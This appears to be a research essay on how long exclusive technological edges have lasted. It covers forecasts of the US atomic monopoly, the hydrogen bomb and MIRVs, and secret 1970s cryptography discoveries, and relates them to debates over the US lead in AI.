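# The track record of expecting a lasting exclusive edge from new technology

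## What counts as a lasting exclusive edge, and how can predictions of one be scored?

An exclusive edge is an advantage from having a technology that rivals lack. A country may get one from a new weapon, or a political party from better data on voters. Those with such an edge have often expected rivals to stay behind for much longer than they did. In *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, published in Lawfare, Arbel and Tokson (2026) write that even before the digital era, weapons that one nation developed "spread rapidly to others with the means to build them". They expect AI to spread faster still, since digital technology is relatively easy to copy or reverse-engineer. They allow two exceptions, stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet lithography (the process for printing the most advanced chips), where leads have lasted for decades.

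Unless someone specifies beforehand which rivals have "the means to build them", every slow follower can be classified afterwards as lacking them, and then nothing could count against the claim.

How long an edge lasts matters to AI safety because several plans for getting through the arrival of very powerful AI depend on somebody staying ahead for a while. In this field, a lab is an organisation that trains advanced AI models. A frontier model is at or near the highest capability any lab has reached. An open-weight model is one whose parameters (the numbers that make up the trained model) anyone can download, run and change.

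*2028* (2026), a policy paper from the AI lab Anthropic, argues that the United States and its allies may be able to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months over China. They would have to tighten export controls on chips and stop Chinese labs from distilling American models, which means training new models on the American models' outputs. Anthropic expects such a lead to ease the pressure to release models before proper safety work, and to help in safety talks with Chinese experts. The forecasting group AI Futures Project proposes ways for the US government to slow American labs down. In the worked example in its *How to pace the US frontier*, development at full speed carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and outside risk assessors with the power to hold labs back could cut that to around 40% "while staying ahead of China". In Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*,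 writers from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, recommend that the US extend its lead "to buy more time to manage risks". In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, calls for slower capability gains so that work on preventing harm can keep up. How much a leader can slow down without losing its lead depends on how far behind the followers are and how fast they are catching up.

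### Three beliefs that people run together

Somebody who says "we are ahead and will stay ahead" may hold any of these beliefs, or all of them:

- Rivals cannot match us.
- Rivals will not match us soon.
- Our edge will still matter once they do.

A prediction that a rival cannot match a technology is about ability, so a single match refutes it, however late. The lack of a match is very weak evidence for the prediction, since the rival may not have tried. If the prediction is only that a match won't come soon, nobody can check it without a date. A general who thinks the enemy will never be able to build a certain weapon, and then sees them build it thirty years later, was wrong about their ability but still made decent plans.

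The belief that an edge will still matter is the hardest to test, because an edge can keep mattering after a rival matches the technology, or stop mattering before any rival does. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that the real American edge over China is about nine times the AI compute (the chips and data centres that train and run models), rather than a few months of research. If that is right, a Chinese lab could reproduce the best American model tomorrow and most of the edge would remain. *The Temporal Limits of Technological Advantage* (Brow, 2017), by a US Air Force officer, says that adversaries considerably reduced the edge from American stealth aircraft and precision-guided weapons by developing ways to keep American forces out of an area. Those methods worked whether or not anyone had built an equal stealth aircraft.

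In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Abiri (2025) similarly separates three assumptions behind the case for dropping AI safety rules in order to beat China. The "Durable Lead Assumption" is that a burst of speed produces a long-lasting lead. The other two are that safety rules slow development enough to matter and that arriving first increases security on balance. Abiri's main evidence against a durable lead is that Chinese models closed most of the gap on standard tests within about a year. This is relevant to "not soon", but it is weak evidence on whether a country with far more chips keeps an advantage after its rival's best model scores the same.

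Anthropic's paper contains hints of all three beliefs. Anthropic writes that Chinese labs "simply do not have sufficient domestic compute to compete", which is close to claiming that they cannot catch up. Its figure of 12 to 24 months is a claim about timing. It also expects the compute advantage to compound into better algorithms and then into "a durable lead in AI itself". But it concedes that China could make up for weaker models by deploying them faster across its economy and security forces. The outcome in 2028 could easily support one of these beliefs and refute another.

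### Lead, gap and catch-up time

People also use "lead" for several different quantities. The calendar lead is how long ago the leader reached the follower's present level. The capability gap is the difference in what the two can do at the same moment. Catch-up time is how long the follower would need to reach the leader's present level if the leader stopped advancing. Diffusion is the spread of a technology from those who had it first to others by any route, such as a published paper, a stolen file, a hired engineer, or a disassembled product. The economist Gan separates these quantities in a model of a leader and a follower in AI (*Agreements Have a Clock*, 2026), and a small example built on Gan's equations shows how much they can differ.

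Suppose capability is measured in points. The leader has 160 and the follower has 100, and each gains 10 a month. The capability gap is 60 points, and the calendar lead is six months, because the leader passed 100 six months ago. Suppose also that the follower gains only 2 of its 10 monthly points through its own research. The other 8 come from diffusion, which closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month (8 out of 60, or about 13%).

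Then the leader stops at 160. Anyone going by the calendar lead would expect the follower to draw level in six months. But as the gap shrinks there is less left to copy, and the follower slows down. After six months it is at about 141. It reaches 160 only after twelve. In symbols, if G is the gap when the leader stops, a the follower's own research speed and δ the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, then

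catch-up time = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

With G = 60, a = 2 and δ = 8/60, the catch-up time is 12.1 months. A follower that gained all 10 points through its own work would need six months. So if two followers have the same capability gap and are behind by the same calendar time, the one that copies more can take about twice as long to catch up once the leader stops. This is a little counterintuitive, because heavy copying is usually the reason people give for thinking a lead is fragile.

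Gan's full model has a similar follower, six months behind and twelve months from catching up, which gets 81% of its initial progress from diffusion. Gan calculated that share, rather than measuring it, from the lead and catch-up time that the AI Futures Project had proposed, and it changes a lot when they change. In the simpler version of the model, with a catch-up time of twelve months, the share is 94% if the calendar lead is four months and 58% if it is eight. Gan also lets compute grow while both sides pause. The capability gap then stays fixed, but the time a follower would need to close it by cheating on the pause falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 after a year and 5.7 after two. A follower six months behind but with as much compute as the leader would need only 4.4 months, because it has more compute now than the leader had when it made the same progress.

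The choice between months and points also affects comparisons in practice. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic studies evaluate AI, compares models primarily on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, rather than by months since release, because months cannot capture differences between models of different capability tiers. Gaps in points can also be hard to interpret. United Nations University relays the 2026 AI Index's finding that the performance gap between American and Chinese models has effectively closed, with the top models of six companies within 25 points of each other on a public leaderboard, while Anthropic's paper put American systems at least several months ahead. Both can be true if several months of progress move a model only a few points on that leaderboard.

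Forecasters also need to specify what the lead is in. RAND, a research organisation, models two economies competing over artificial general intelligence and tracks separate gaps in the quality of the technology, in how intensively each side deploys it and in hardware. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, complains that Amodei warns of a Chinese lead without specifying which capabilities it would cover, how large it would be or how long it would last. Without those details, almost any later outcome will fit the warning.

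### Five questions for scoring a prediction

To score a past expectation, one needs answers to these questions:

1. Who expected what, and when?
2. How long did the edge last?
3. What ended it?
4. What decisions rested on the expectation?
5. Was the edge as valuable as its owner believed?

To be scored, a prediction has to have been recorded before the outcome, and it should specify how long the edge will last and over which rival. A prediction of a "durable lead" can't be scored without those details. The rival matters because, as Brow points out, an advantage over a terrorist group or a poor state is easier to get and lasts longer than one over a competitor with similar means. Anthropic's prediction of a 12 to 24 month lead is fairly good by this standard, since it includes a number, a rival, a target year and the condition that governments act on chips and distillation. If governments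 don't act, the prediction remains untested, and it would be unfair to mark it wrong.

The start and end dates of an exclusive edge are both open to argument. Heinrich Hertz found the principle of radar in Germany in 1886–87, and Christian Hülsmeyer built the first practical device there in 1904, but it was Britain that drew the advantage from radar, in the Battle of Britain in 1940. Dating the edge from the first working device would therefore credit it to Germany instead of Britain. For this reason, Brow looks at how well each state fitted a technology into its way of fighting, alongside its politics, industry and secrecy.

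An edge can end through theft, copying, a countermeasure, or independent discovery, in which a rival makes the same finding without copying. Using a new technology can also end the edge because, as Brow notes, other countries then know at least that it is feasible. Arbel and Tokson see the same effect in AI. OpenAI released o1, its first model built to reason at length before answering, in September 2024 and kept quiet about the method. Four months later, the Chinese lab DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1. Better secrecy about OpenAI's method would not have hidden the fact that it worked. The cause of an ending therefore matters as well as its date, because an owner who blames spies will tighten security, which won't stop a rival who only needed to know that the technology was possible.

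We ask about decisions because a bad forecast does harm only if someone acts on it. Basic estimates put the cost of the Pentagon's 2014 "third offset" programme, which was meant to regain a technological lead, at $18 billion or more over its first five years. Brow's thesis is largely an attempt to find out how many years of advantage such spending buys. Abiri worries that if governments put off safety rules until they have won, and the lead then disappears, they will have neither the lead nor the rules.

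The value of an edge should be scored separately from its duration, because long-lived edges can disappoint and short-lived ones can still be valuable. The American edge in stealth lasted, but the United States designed stealth for use against the Soviet Union and then used it mainly against much weaker opponents, including Iraq in 1991. Its long run of successes against lesser air defences does not establish how much it was worth against the Soviet Union.

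### Choosing cases in hindsight

People remember failed predictions of a lasting edge, several of them about the American monopoly on the atomic bomb, more than predictions that came true. An official who expected a ten-year lead and got one is easily forgotten. Even careful authors choose cases by outcome. Brow selected stealth primarily because its advantage lasted so long, and describes the atomic advantage as relatively short when explaining that choice. This is a sensible way to find out what separates long edges from short ones, but it can't show how common either is.

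Secrecy probably also makes exclusive edges look shorter than they were. An agency whose method nobody else ever found has little reason to announce it, so in fields like code-breaking, outsiders mostly learn of the secrets that got out. Leaving out edges that still hold, because their final length is unknown, probably has the same effect, since it excludes the longest ones.

Statistics on larger sets of cases only partly remove the difficulty. The political scientist Michael Horowitz holds that adopting a military innovation takes both money and the capacity to reorganise, and others have tested this theory on data about how innovations spread. In an exchange on the scholarly forum H-Diplo, critics report that the statistical support for applying it to suicide terrorism disappears once they correct problems in Horowitz's research design. They still think that organisation matters for military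 innovations in general. But if research design can change a result even with a proper dataset, conclusions drawn from a handful of well-known stories need even more caution.

Some early owners of a technology never expected to keep it exclusive. Google developed the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, and published it in 2017. OpenAI then used it to overtake Google. Google's loss of its lead counts as a failed prediction only if somebody at Google had predicted keeping it. The same applies to a lab that releases an open-weight model, because the lab gives up exclusivity on purpose.

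Finally, "matched" can mean that a rival has made a first copy or that it can use the technology equally well at scale, which may take years longer. Horowitz attributes the delay to the follower having to change how it recruits, trains and operates as well as pay for the technology, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's summary of *The Diffusion of Military Power*. People who want to show that edges are short will tend to quote the date of the first copy, and their opponents the date of equal use. Which date matters depends on the danger. For the balance between two armies, the date of equal use is mostly the one that matters. But if a small group could use a capability to do great harm, the edge ends with the first copy outside the owner's control, and an open-weight release puts that copy within reach of anyone who can run it.

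## How long did the United States expect to be the only country with the atomic bomb?

The United States was the only country with an atomic bomb for four years and six weeks, from its first test on 16 July 1945 to the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949. American officials and scientists made many forecasts of how long this would last, ranging from two years to forever, and almost all were too long.

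### The forecasts, 1945 to 1949

General Leslie Groves ran the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb, and knew more of its secrets than anyone else. In *How Long Until Armageddon?*, the historian Michael Gordin follows three forecasts Groves made in the autumn of 1945. In September, Groves told the War Department that the Soviets would need seven to ten years to build a bomb at a normal peacetime pace. In October, he told the House of Representatives that another great power would need five to twenty years, depending on how hard it tried. In November, he told the Senate that a Soviet programme in complete secrecy would take fifteen to twenty years, "more likely the latter".

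President Truman went further. According to Contingent Magazine's *Blood on Our Hands* (2023), he asked Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the Los Alamos laboratory that designed the bomb, on 25 October 1945 when the Soviets would have one. Oppenheimer said he did not know, and Truman answered, "Never". Nobody recorded the meeting, and the same article shows how much Truman's other remarks changed as people retold them, so the word is probably better evidence of his attitude than of a considered forecast. He kept that attitude even after the Soviet test, when he wondered how "those Asiatics" had managed it, according to Houghton (2014) in *(W)Archives*.

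Physicists tended to expect a shorter monopoly. Leo Szilard told Congress in October 1945 that it might last six years, and Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz published an estimate of five years in 1946. But Arthur Compton, who had directed the project's Chicago laboratory, said in May 1948 that the Soviets needed at least four more years and that it would be no surprise if they took until 1970. Oppenheimer wrote in April 1948 that they would not have a bomb "for a long time to come". When lawyers read this back to him at a hearing in 1954, he called it "a bad guess". Senator Arthur Vandenberg was unusual in guessing too short a time, "perhaps two years", in December 1945. Four months later he raised his estimate to five years at most, which was right.

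The official estimates came from the CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates (ORE) and are quoted in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005). In October 1946 ORE expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 it had settled on mid-1950 as the earliest possible date and mid-1953 as the most probable, and it repeated this on 24 August 1949, five days before the first Soviet test. Burr (2009), introducing a set of declassified documents, notes that ORE gave mid-1953 again on 20 September, three weeks after the test. By then an American weather plane had already collected radioactive debris from the test between Japan and Alaska.

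| Forecast | First Soviet bomb expected | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Groves, September 1945 | 1952–55 | 3 to 6 years too late |
| Szilard, October 1945 | 1951 | 2 years too late |
| Truman, October 1945 | never | unlimited |
| Groves, November 1945 | 1960–65 | 11 to 16 years too late |
| Vandenberg, December 1945 | late 1947 | 1 year 8 months too early |
| Bethe and Seitz, 1946 | 1951 | about 2 years too late |
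| ORE, October 1946 | 1950–53 | 4 months to 4 years too late |
| Oppenheimer, April 1948 | not for "a long time" | no date given; it took 16 months |
| Compton, May 1948 | 1952 or later | at least 2½ years too late |
| ORE, July 1948 to August 1949 | mid-1950 at the earliest | 10 months too late |
| ORE, same reports | mid-1953 most probably | 3 years 10 months too late |

After the test, the CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told Congress that the agency had been wrong by only "a few months". The agency's forecast had included two dates, so he could choose which one to measure the error from. The error was a few months counting from mid-1950, but 46 months counting from the date his own analysts thought most probable.

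Gordin judges the forecasters as a group more charitably, because most of them never specified whether "having a bomb" meant a working reactor, a first test, or a stockpile with aircraft to carry it. Mid-1953 was quite a good forecast for a stockpile. According to Burr, the Soviets had only a handful of deliverable weapons at the end of 1951 and began to produce them in quantity in 1953. But this doesn't excuse the CIA's forecast, because its memorandum of September 1948 gave mid-1953 as the probable date of the first test explosion.

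### Why they expected too long a wait

The official estimates depended heavily on uranium supply. Through an Anglo-American body called the Combined Development Trust, Groves controlled 97% of the world's known uranium, most of it from the Belgian Congo. The best ore in Western hands was more than half uranium, while the Soviets often had to use ore with 1 or 2%. The shortage did slow them down. But the known supply was a poor guide to the total, because few people had looked for uranium before the war, when its main use was in yellow pigment. Once Stalin wanted it, prospectors found large deposits in Soviet-occupied Germany within about a year. The Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), with the leading historian of the Soviet bomb, cites official figures of over 600,000 people in the project by 1951, about 200,000 of them in Eastern Europe, mainly mining uranium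 in East Germany.

American analysts had a chance to notice this. From December 1946 a chemical engineer at a factory in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that it was making very pure calcium, which can be used to extract uranium metal from ore. By January 1947 the factory was shipping 30 tons a month on trains that the engineer watched being loaded. The entire United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. According to Steury, this was enough calcium for up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month, and wartime aerial photographs supported the engineer's account. In June 1947 the analysts accepted that the calcium pointed to two large plutonium reactors. But their estimate of Soviet ore, based on pre-war geological surveys, was too low to support such a project. They trusted that estimate over the engineer's reports and concluded that the project must be going badly.

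The same report's worst-case forecast was much more accurate. It gave January 1950 as the earliest date for a Soviet bomb if the Soviets kept to the American pace from that point on. They tested their first bomb four months before that date.

Groves's estimate of twenty years came more from his low opinion of Soviet industry. In May 1945 he telephoned G. W. Read of DuPont, the company behind the Hanford plutonium plant. Read had heard how Soviet mechanics treated the machines at an ammonia plant in Moscow, and thought the Soviets would not "live long enough" to build a Hanford. According to Houghton, other executives who met a government committee on 1 June were also dismissive, but some of their estimates were much lower than twenty years. DuPont's president, Walter Carpenter, said the Soviets would need at least four or five years to build a plant like Hanford if they had the basic plans.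 James Rafferty of Union Carbide said they would need at least ten for a gaseous diffusion plant, which enriches uranium for bombs by passing uranium gas through millions of delicate barriers.

The Soviets, like the Americans, tried every route, but they needed only one to work. Their first bomb used plutonium and came four years after Hiroshima, close to Carpenter's figure. They did not have highly enriched uranium until 1951. Groves was thinking of the whole American effort, and in June 1948 he still wrote that the Soviets could not have repeated it within a decade even with complete blueprints.

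Groves also assumed that the Soviets had a normal government. Gordin thinks the obstacles Groves named were the ones that delayed the Soviets most, but that he failed to account for Stalin, who could strip factories from Eastern Europe and starve the civilian economy without facing unrest. Even so, the Soviet project finished two years behind its own schedule, though the Americans thought it had been astonishingly quick. Its scientific director, Igor Kurchatov, first promised a bomb for 1947, but problems with the first plutonium reactor then shut the reactor down for a year.

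The United States also knew very little about what was happening inside the Soviet Union. It had no agents there, and Soviet physicists had stopped publishing on the subject. *The Principal Uncertainty* (Houghton, 2013), a dissertation on atomic intelligence, adds that the United States had dismantled the organisation that had correctly judged the German bomb programme during the war. American leaders assumed they had years, perhaps decades, so they rebuilt it without hurry, which weakened the effort that might have corrected their assumption. Of the roughly 80 estimates that ORE wrote between 1946 and 1949, none was devoted to the Soviet atomic programme. Its analysts knew that the Soviets could make heavy water, one of two materials suitable for a plutonium reactor. According to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*, they did not know that Kurchatov had chosen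 the other, graphite.

Nobody allowed for spies either. The physicist Klaus Fuchs, who worked at Los Alamos from 1944, gave the Soviets a description of the plutonium bomb, and there were other spies. ORE believed as late as July 1950 that the Soviets had gained nothing from penetrating the Manhattan Project. Secrecy probably also made the forecasts worse. Gordin finds that people with more access to secrets tended to expect a longer monopoly, and only insiders knew about the uranium holdings.

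Finally, Hiroshima had proved that a bomb could be built. Steury calls this an "incalculable advantage" for the Soviets, and the history of their project supports him. In October 1941 they obtained a British report on how to build a uranium bomb, but they did nothing with it. Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trick to make the Soviet Union waste money. As late as May 1945, he and Kurchatov were asking for only about 400 more people. It took the public demonstration at Hiroshima to make Stalin spend heavily on the project. He made the bomb the state's highest priority on 20 August 1945, two weeks after the attack, and the first Soviet test followed four years and nine days later.

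### How much time did the spies save?

Fuchs's information was useful because the Soviets had no plutonium of their own to experiment on. Plutonium tends to split spontaneously, which rules out the simplest bomb design. Fuchs told them about this problem and the American solution, implosion, in which ordinary explosives squeeze the plutonium from all sides. The Soviets could therefore settle the design while still building their reactor, and they chose to copy the American bomb because they were under pressure to be quick.

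Historians mostly estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union one to three years. Burr says a year or two. Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), an account of Holloway's book, gives 1951 or 1952 as the likely date of a Soviet bomb without espionage. A biography of Melita Norwood, who spied for Moscow in Britain, credits her with speeding up the Soviet bomb by five years. The biographer was a friend of hers, however, and History News Network's *British spy Melita Norwood helped speed up USSR's atomic bomb programme* describes the book as controversial. The five-year figure is also hard to reconcile with Holloway's account of how advanced Soviet physicists already were. The record of Soviet espionage may still be incomplete. Historians identified a fourth Los Alamos spy, the engineer Oscar Seborer, only after 70 years, as The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy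 in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019) reports.

If espionage saved the Soviets one or two years, it accounts for roughly a quarter to a half of the 46-month error in the CIA's most probable date, but very little of Groves's sixteen-year error. Perfect security might have made the physicists' forecasts of a Soviet bomb in 1951 correct, but the American monopoly would still have ended long before Groves expected.

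### Who came close, and why?

Bethe and Seitz judged a country's prospects by its incentive to build a bomb, its scientists, its technology, its starting point and its access to uranium. They and many of their colleagues had known Soviet physicists before the war and thought them as capable as the people at Los Alamos. Gordin warns against giving them too much credit, because the physics was the easy part and Stalin's ruthlessness made up for the difficulty of the rest. British intelligence came even closer in July 1948 with a forecast of January 1951, although it relied mainly on the same mistaken beliefs about uranium as the CIA.

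The Air Force was the only American institution that predicted correctly when the Soviets would have an atomic bomb, according to Marginal Revolution's *Estimating when the Soviets could produce a nuclear weapon* (2010), a summary of Gordin's book on the subject. The Joint Chiefs of Staff predicted the mid- to late 1950s. Gordin thinks self-interest influenced the Air Force's estimate, because it was the service that would deliver American atomic bombs and an early Soviet bomb would make it more important. The Navy had the opposite interest and gave a later date. It's hard to tell whether the Air Force reasoned better or was biased and happened to be right.

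The Americans had taken about three and a half years to build the bomb. Anyone who assumed in August 1945 that the Soviets would start at once and take equally long would have predicted February 1949. That was six months too early, but this very crude method would still have been more accurate than nearly all of the forecasts. This is easy to see in hindsight, and it's only one case. Gordin notes that no country has ever been faster than the Manhattan Project, so the leader's own time may work better as a minimum than as a best guess.

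### What rested on the monopoly

Decisions about diplomacy, demobilisation and where to station forces all depended on how long the monopoly would last. Secretary of State James Byrnes hoped to use the bomb to put political pressure on the Soviet Union, but it gave the United States surprisingly little leverage. The United States had 9 bombs in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 56 in 1948, and Stalin knew from Fuchs how few there were. Carnegie Quarterly describes Stalin's policy as building a bomb while making sure that the Americans gained nothing from theirs in the meantime. Soviet negotiators took a hard line to show they were not afraid, and Stalin blockaded Berlin in 1948, while the United States was still the only country with the bomb.

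The United States gained its large military advantage after its monopoly ended in 1949. Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation about a study from the Russian weapons laboratory, which concluded that even the thousand or so American bombs of 1953 would not have won a war against the Soviet Union. By 1957 the United States had perhaps 5,000 weapons, including hydrogen bombs, and could have turned the Soviet Union into "a radioactive desert". This capability gap was far more dangerous for the Soviets than the monopoly had been.

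From 1947 the Air Force built a system to detect foreign nuclear tests, a decision that did not rely on the forecasts. It did so partly because Lewis Strauss of the Atomic Energy Commission feared an "atomic Pearl Harbor". The system was running routinely by the spring of 1949, four years before the date ORE thought most probable for a Soviet bomb, and Washington learned of the Soviet test within weeks because of it.

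The loss of the monopoly quickly changed U.S. policy. It was one of the reasons for NSC 68, a government report of April 1950 that called for a massive increase in military spending. Burr adds that having the bomb made Stalin more willing to support North Korea's invasion of the South. Washington was now reacting to a Soviet stockpile that barely existed. In October 1949, Air Force intelligence credited the Soviets with the ability to bomb the northwestern United States. This was an early case of the opposite error, overestimating a rival, which happened again with the "missile gap" of the late 1950s.

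### The hydrogen bomb: nine months or three years?

A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic bomb to set off nuclear fusion, and can be far more powerful than an atomic bomb alone. The United States tested its first full-scale hydrogen bomb, called Mike, in November 1952. The Soviets tested a thermonuclear device in August 1953, which the CIA's history staff described as "a scant nine months" later. The Wilson Center says the timing shocked the United States, as the timing of the first Soviet atomic test had in 1949.

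Holloway disputes that the two were comparable. Mike yielded ten megatons. The Soviet device, the "layer cake", alternated layers of atomic explosive and fusion fuel. It yielded about 400 kilotons, a twenty-fifth as much, and its designers could not scale it up without limit. The Soviets first tested a two-stage design like the American one in November 1955, at 1.6 megatons. The American lead was therefore three years for someone comparing the technology, but nine months for someone worried about the first Soviet bomb much more powerful than Nagasaki's.

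Espionage mattered less this time. In 1948 Fuchs passed on an early American concept for a hydrogen bomb, and the Soviets set up two groups to work on the problem but showed the stolen material to only one. Andrei Sakharov, who came up with the layer cake, was in the other group. Beria let the work wait until Truman announced in early 1950 that the United States would build a hydrogen bomb. Stalin signed the orders for a Soviet one within about a month. In 1955 the Soviet scientists told their leaders that they did not know whether the Americans had found the two-stage idea, but thought it likely from the size of the American explosions. Holloway takes this as a sign that the Soviet scientists had found the idea themselves, although competition with the Americans had spurred them on.

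### Missiles with several warheads

In August 1968 the United States began testing MIRVs (multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles), which let one missile deliver several nuclear warheads to separate targets. *The Origin of MIRV* dates American deployment to 1970 on land and 1971 on submarines, and Soviet deployment to 1975 and 1978 respectively. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, puts the first Soviet deployment in 1974. The American lead was therefore four or five years on land and about seven at sea.

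When the Soviets began testing MIRVs in the summer of 1973, the United States had thought they were five years away from developing the technology, according to Time's *Arming to Disarm in the Age of Detente*. Even after the tests, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger did not expect the Soviets to finish developing it before 1976.

Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, told senators in June 1972 that he was confident of keeping the lead in warheads for the five years of a new arms agreement, even if the Soviets deployed MIRVs. Kieninger (2016), in *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, treats the administration's confidence as a serious misjudgment of Soviet speed. But the American lead may have lasted the five years, as Kissinger expected. The White House counted about 5,900 American warheads and 3,700 Soviet ones in 1972. The Soviets later added around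 500 warheads a year to their land-based missiles, which would have brought their total to about 5,200 by 1977.

The bigger mistake was about what would happen once both sides had MIRVs. MIRVs multiply the warheads a country's missiles can deliver, and the Soviets had more land-based missiles than the Americans, many of them larger. In 1969 the US arms control agency calculated that 400 Soviet SS-9s with eight warheads each could send 3,200 warheads against America's thousand or so land-based missiles. It expected the Soviets to be able to do this by 1978. Its director, Gerard Smith, wanted both countries to ban MIRVs while only the Americans were testing them.

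Satellites and radar could detect test flights of MIRVs, missiles carrying several separately targeted warheads. But once a country had finished testing, nobody could tell from outside whether a missile carried one warhead or several, so a ban on test flights had to come before then. Nixon and Kissinger wanted to keep the American advantage, and in 1970 they offered a ban with on-site inspections that they knew the Soviets would reject. The United States finished testing that summer. After that, a ban on test flights would have stopped the Soviets from developing a weapon the Americans already had, so Moscow had no reason to accept one. By 1973 Kissinger was warning Nixon that unlimited Soviet MIRVs could put the United States at a disadvantage. He tried to get the Soviets to stop testing them on land-based missiles while the United States kept its own, and privately called the American position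 "so cynical that I'm embarrassed to put it forward".

In December 1974 Kissinger told reporters that he wished he had thought through "the implications of a MIRVed world" more carefully in 1969 and 1970. Arms Control Wonk's *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of* (2009) is sceptical, because Kissinger had told Nixon in a July 1970 memorandum that American missiles would become vulnerable once the Soviets had MIRVs too. He went ahead with MIRVs to offset the 200 to 300 new missiles the Soviets were deploying each year. Unlike Truman, Kissinger never doubted that the Soviets could and would match the technology, but they did so sooner than he expected.

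## Did secret discoveries in cryptography stay secret?

In the 1970s, researchers in Britain and the United States made several important discoveries in cryptography, the mathematics of keeping messages secret, before anyone else and did not reveal them. Outsiders repeated all of them two to fourteen years later. A discovery in cryptography needs only a few people to think of it, whereas the Soviet Union needed uranium, reactors and hundreds of thousands of workers to match the atomic bomb.

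### Public-key cryptography

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages first had to share a secret key, often by courier. A network of 1,000 people needed 499,500 keys for every pair to communicate privately. Public-key cryptography removes the need to share a secret key in advance. Each user has two linked keys, publishes one and keeps the other private. Anyone can encrypt a message with the published key, but only the private key can decrypt it.

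The best-known version, RSA, relies on the fact that multiplying two prime numbers is much easier than recovering them from the result. Suppose the receiver picks 3 and 11 and publishes their product, 33, along with the exponent 3. To send the number 4, the sender works out 4³ = 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. The receiver raises 31 to the power of 7, which is the private key, divides by 33 and gets the remainder 4. The private key is easy to calculate from 3 and 11, but when the primes are hundreds of digits long, nobody has published a practical way to get it from the product alone.

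James Ellis, at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, showed in classified papers in 1970 that public-key encryption was possible, but he had no practical way to do it. According to *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, by the cryptographer Bruce Schneier, Ellis was building on an older idea in which the receiver adds noise to the line and subtracts it afterwards, so the sender needs no key. Ellis's colleague Clifford Cocks described what was essentially RSA in November 1973. In 1974 another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, found a way for two people to agree on a secret key over an open line.

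Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea in 1976, along with a key agreement method very similar to Williamson's. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman found RSA the following spring.

| Discovery | In secret | In the open | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea of public-key cryptography | Ellis, 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | about 6 years |
| RSA | Cocks, 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, 1977 | about 3½ years |
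| Key agreement | Williamson, 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | about 2 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM, by 1974 | Biham and Shamir, 1988–90 | 14 to 16 years |

GCHQ kept its part in these discoveries secret until December 1997, when it began to publish six papers written between 1970 and 1987. Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers* reports that Diffie accepted the agency's claim to parallel invention. GCHQ released Ellis's original papers in 2016, according to The Aperiodical's *GCHQ has declassified James Ellis’s papers on public key cryptography*. GCHQ therefore hid its work for more than twenty years, but academics made the same discoveries within two to six years. Its security seems to have been excellent, and better security would not have prolonged its edge, because the academics had taken nothing from GCHQ.

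No forecast by GCHQ of how long outsiders would need has come to light, so this wasn't a failed prediction like General Groves's. The edge was probably worth very little. As far as outsiders know, GCHQ had not used the method by the time Diffie and Hellman published. A US government profile, *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*, describes the ideas in their paper as the foundation of most security protocols in regular use on the Internet. Public-key cryptography is most useful for letting strangers write to each other securely, so an agency that keeps it to itself gives up most of the benefit.

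### A code-breaking method that lasted longer

In the early 1970s a bank asked IBM for a way to encrypt the traffic of its cash machines. The resulting cipher became a US national standard, the Data Encryption Standard (DES), in 1977. IBM published the whole cipher but not the reasons for its design, and many people suspected a hidden back door. In *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, Coppersmith (1994), one of the designers, explains that by 1974 the IBM team knew a powerful method of breaking ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis, and had built DES to withstand it.

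DES scrambles a message in 16 rounds. In each round it mixes part of the message with part of a secret key and looks up the result in eight small tables. An attacker who tries to follow one message through the cipher soon gets lost, because unknown key bits enter at every table. Differential cryptanalysis follows two messages at once and looks only at where they differ. The mixing operation, written ⊕, gives 1 when two bits differ and 0 when they are the same. If the cipher mixes messages a and b with the same key k, the key cancels out:

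(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b

The attacker therefore knows the difference going into a table without knowing the key. The difference coming out is partly predictable, because some differences occur more often than others. For one input difference to the first table in DES, only 8 of the 16 possible output differences occur, and one of those occurs in 8 of the 32 pairs. The attacker chains such likely steps together from the first round to the last, then encrypts many pairs of messages until one pair comes out with the predicted difference. The attacker can work out some of the key from that pair.

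IBM chose the tables to make every long chain very unlikely. Biham and Shamir (1990) showed in *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* that they could break a version of DES with only eight rounds in a few minutes on a personal computer. But they later estimated that to break all sixteen rounds, an attacker would need to have the victim's machine encrypt about 160 trillion messages of the attacker's choosing. Coppersmith reasonably considers this infeasible.

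The team kept the method secret after discussions with the National Security Agency (NSA), the American counterpart of GCHQ. Coppersmith writes that publication would "weaken the competitive advantage the United States enjoyed over other countries". This is an unusually clear record of people keeping a discovery secret to preserve an exclusive edge, though it doesn't include an estimate of how long the edge would last.

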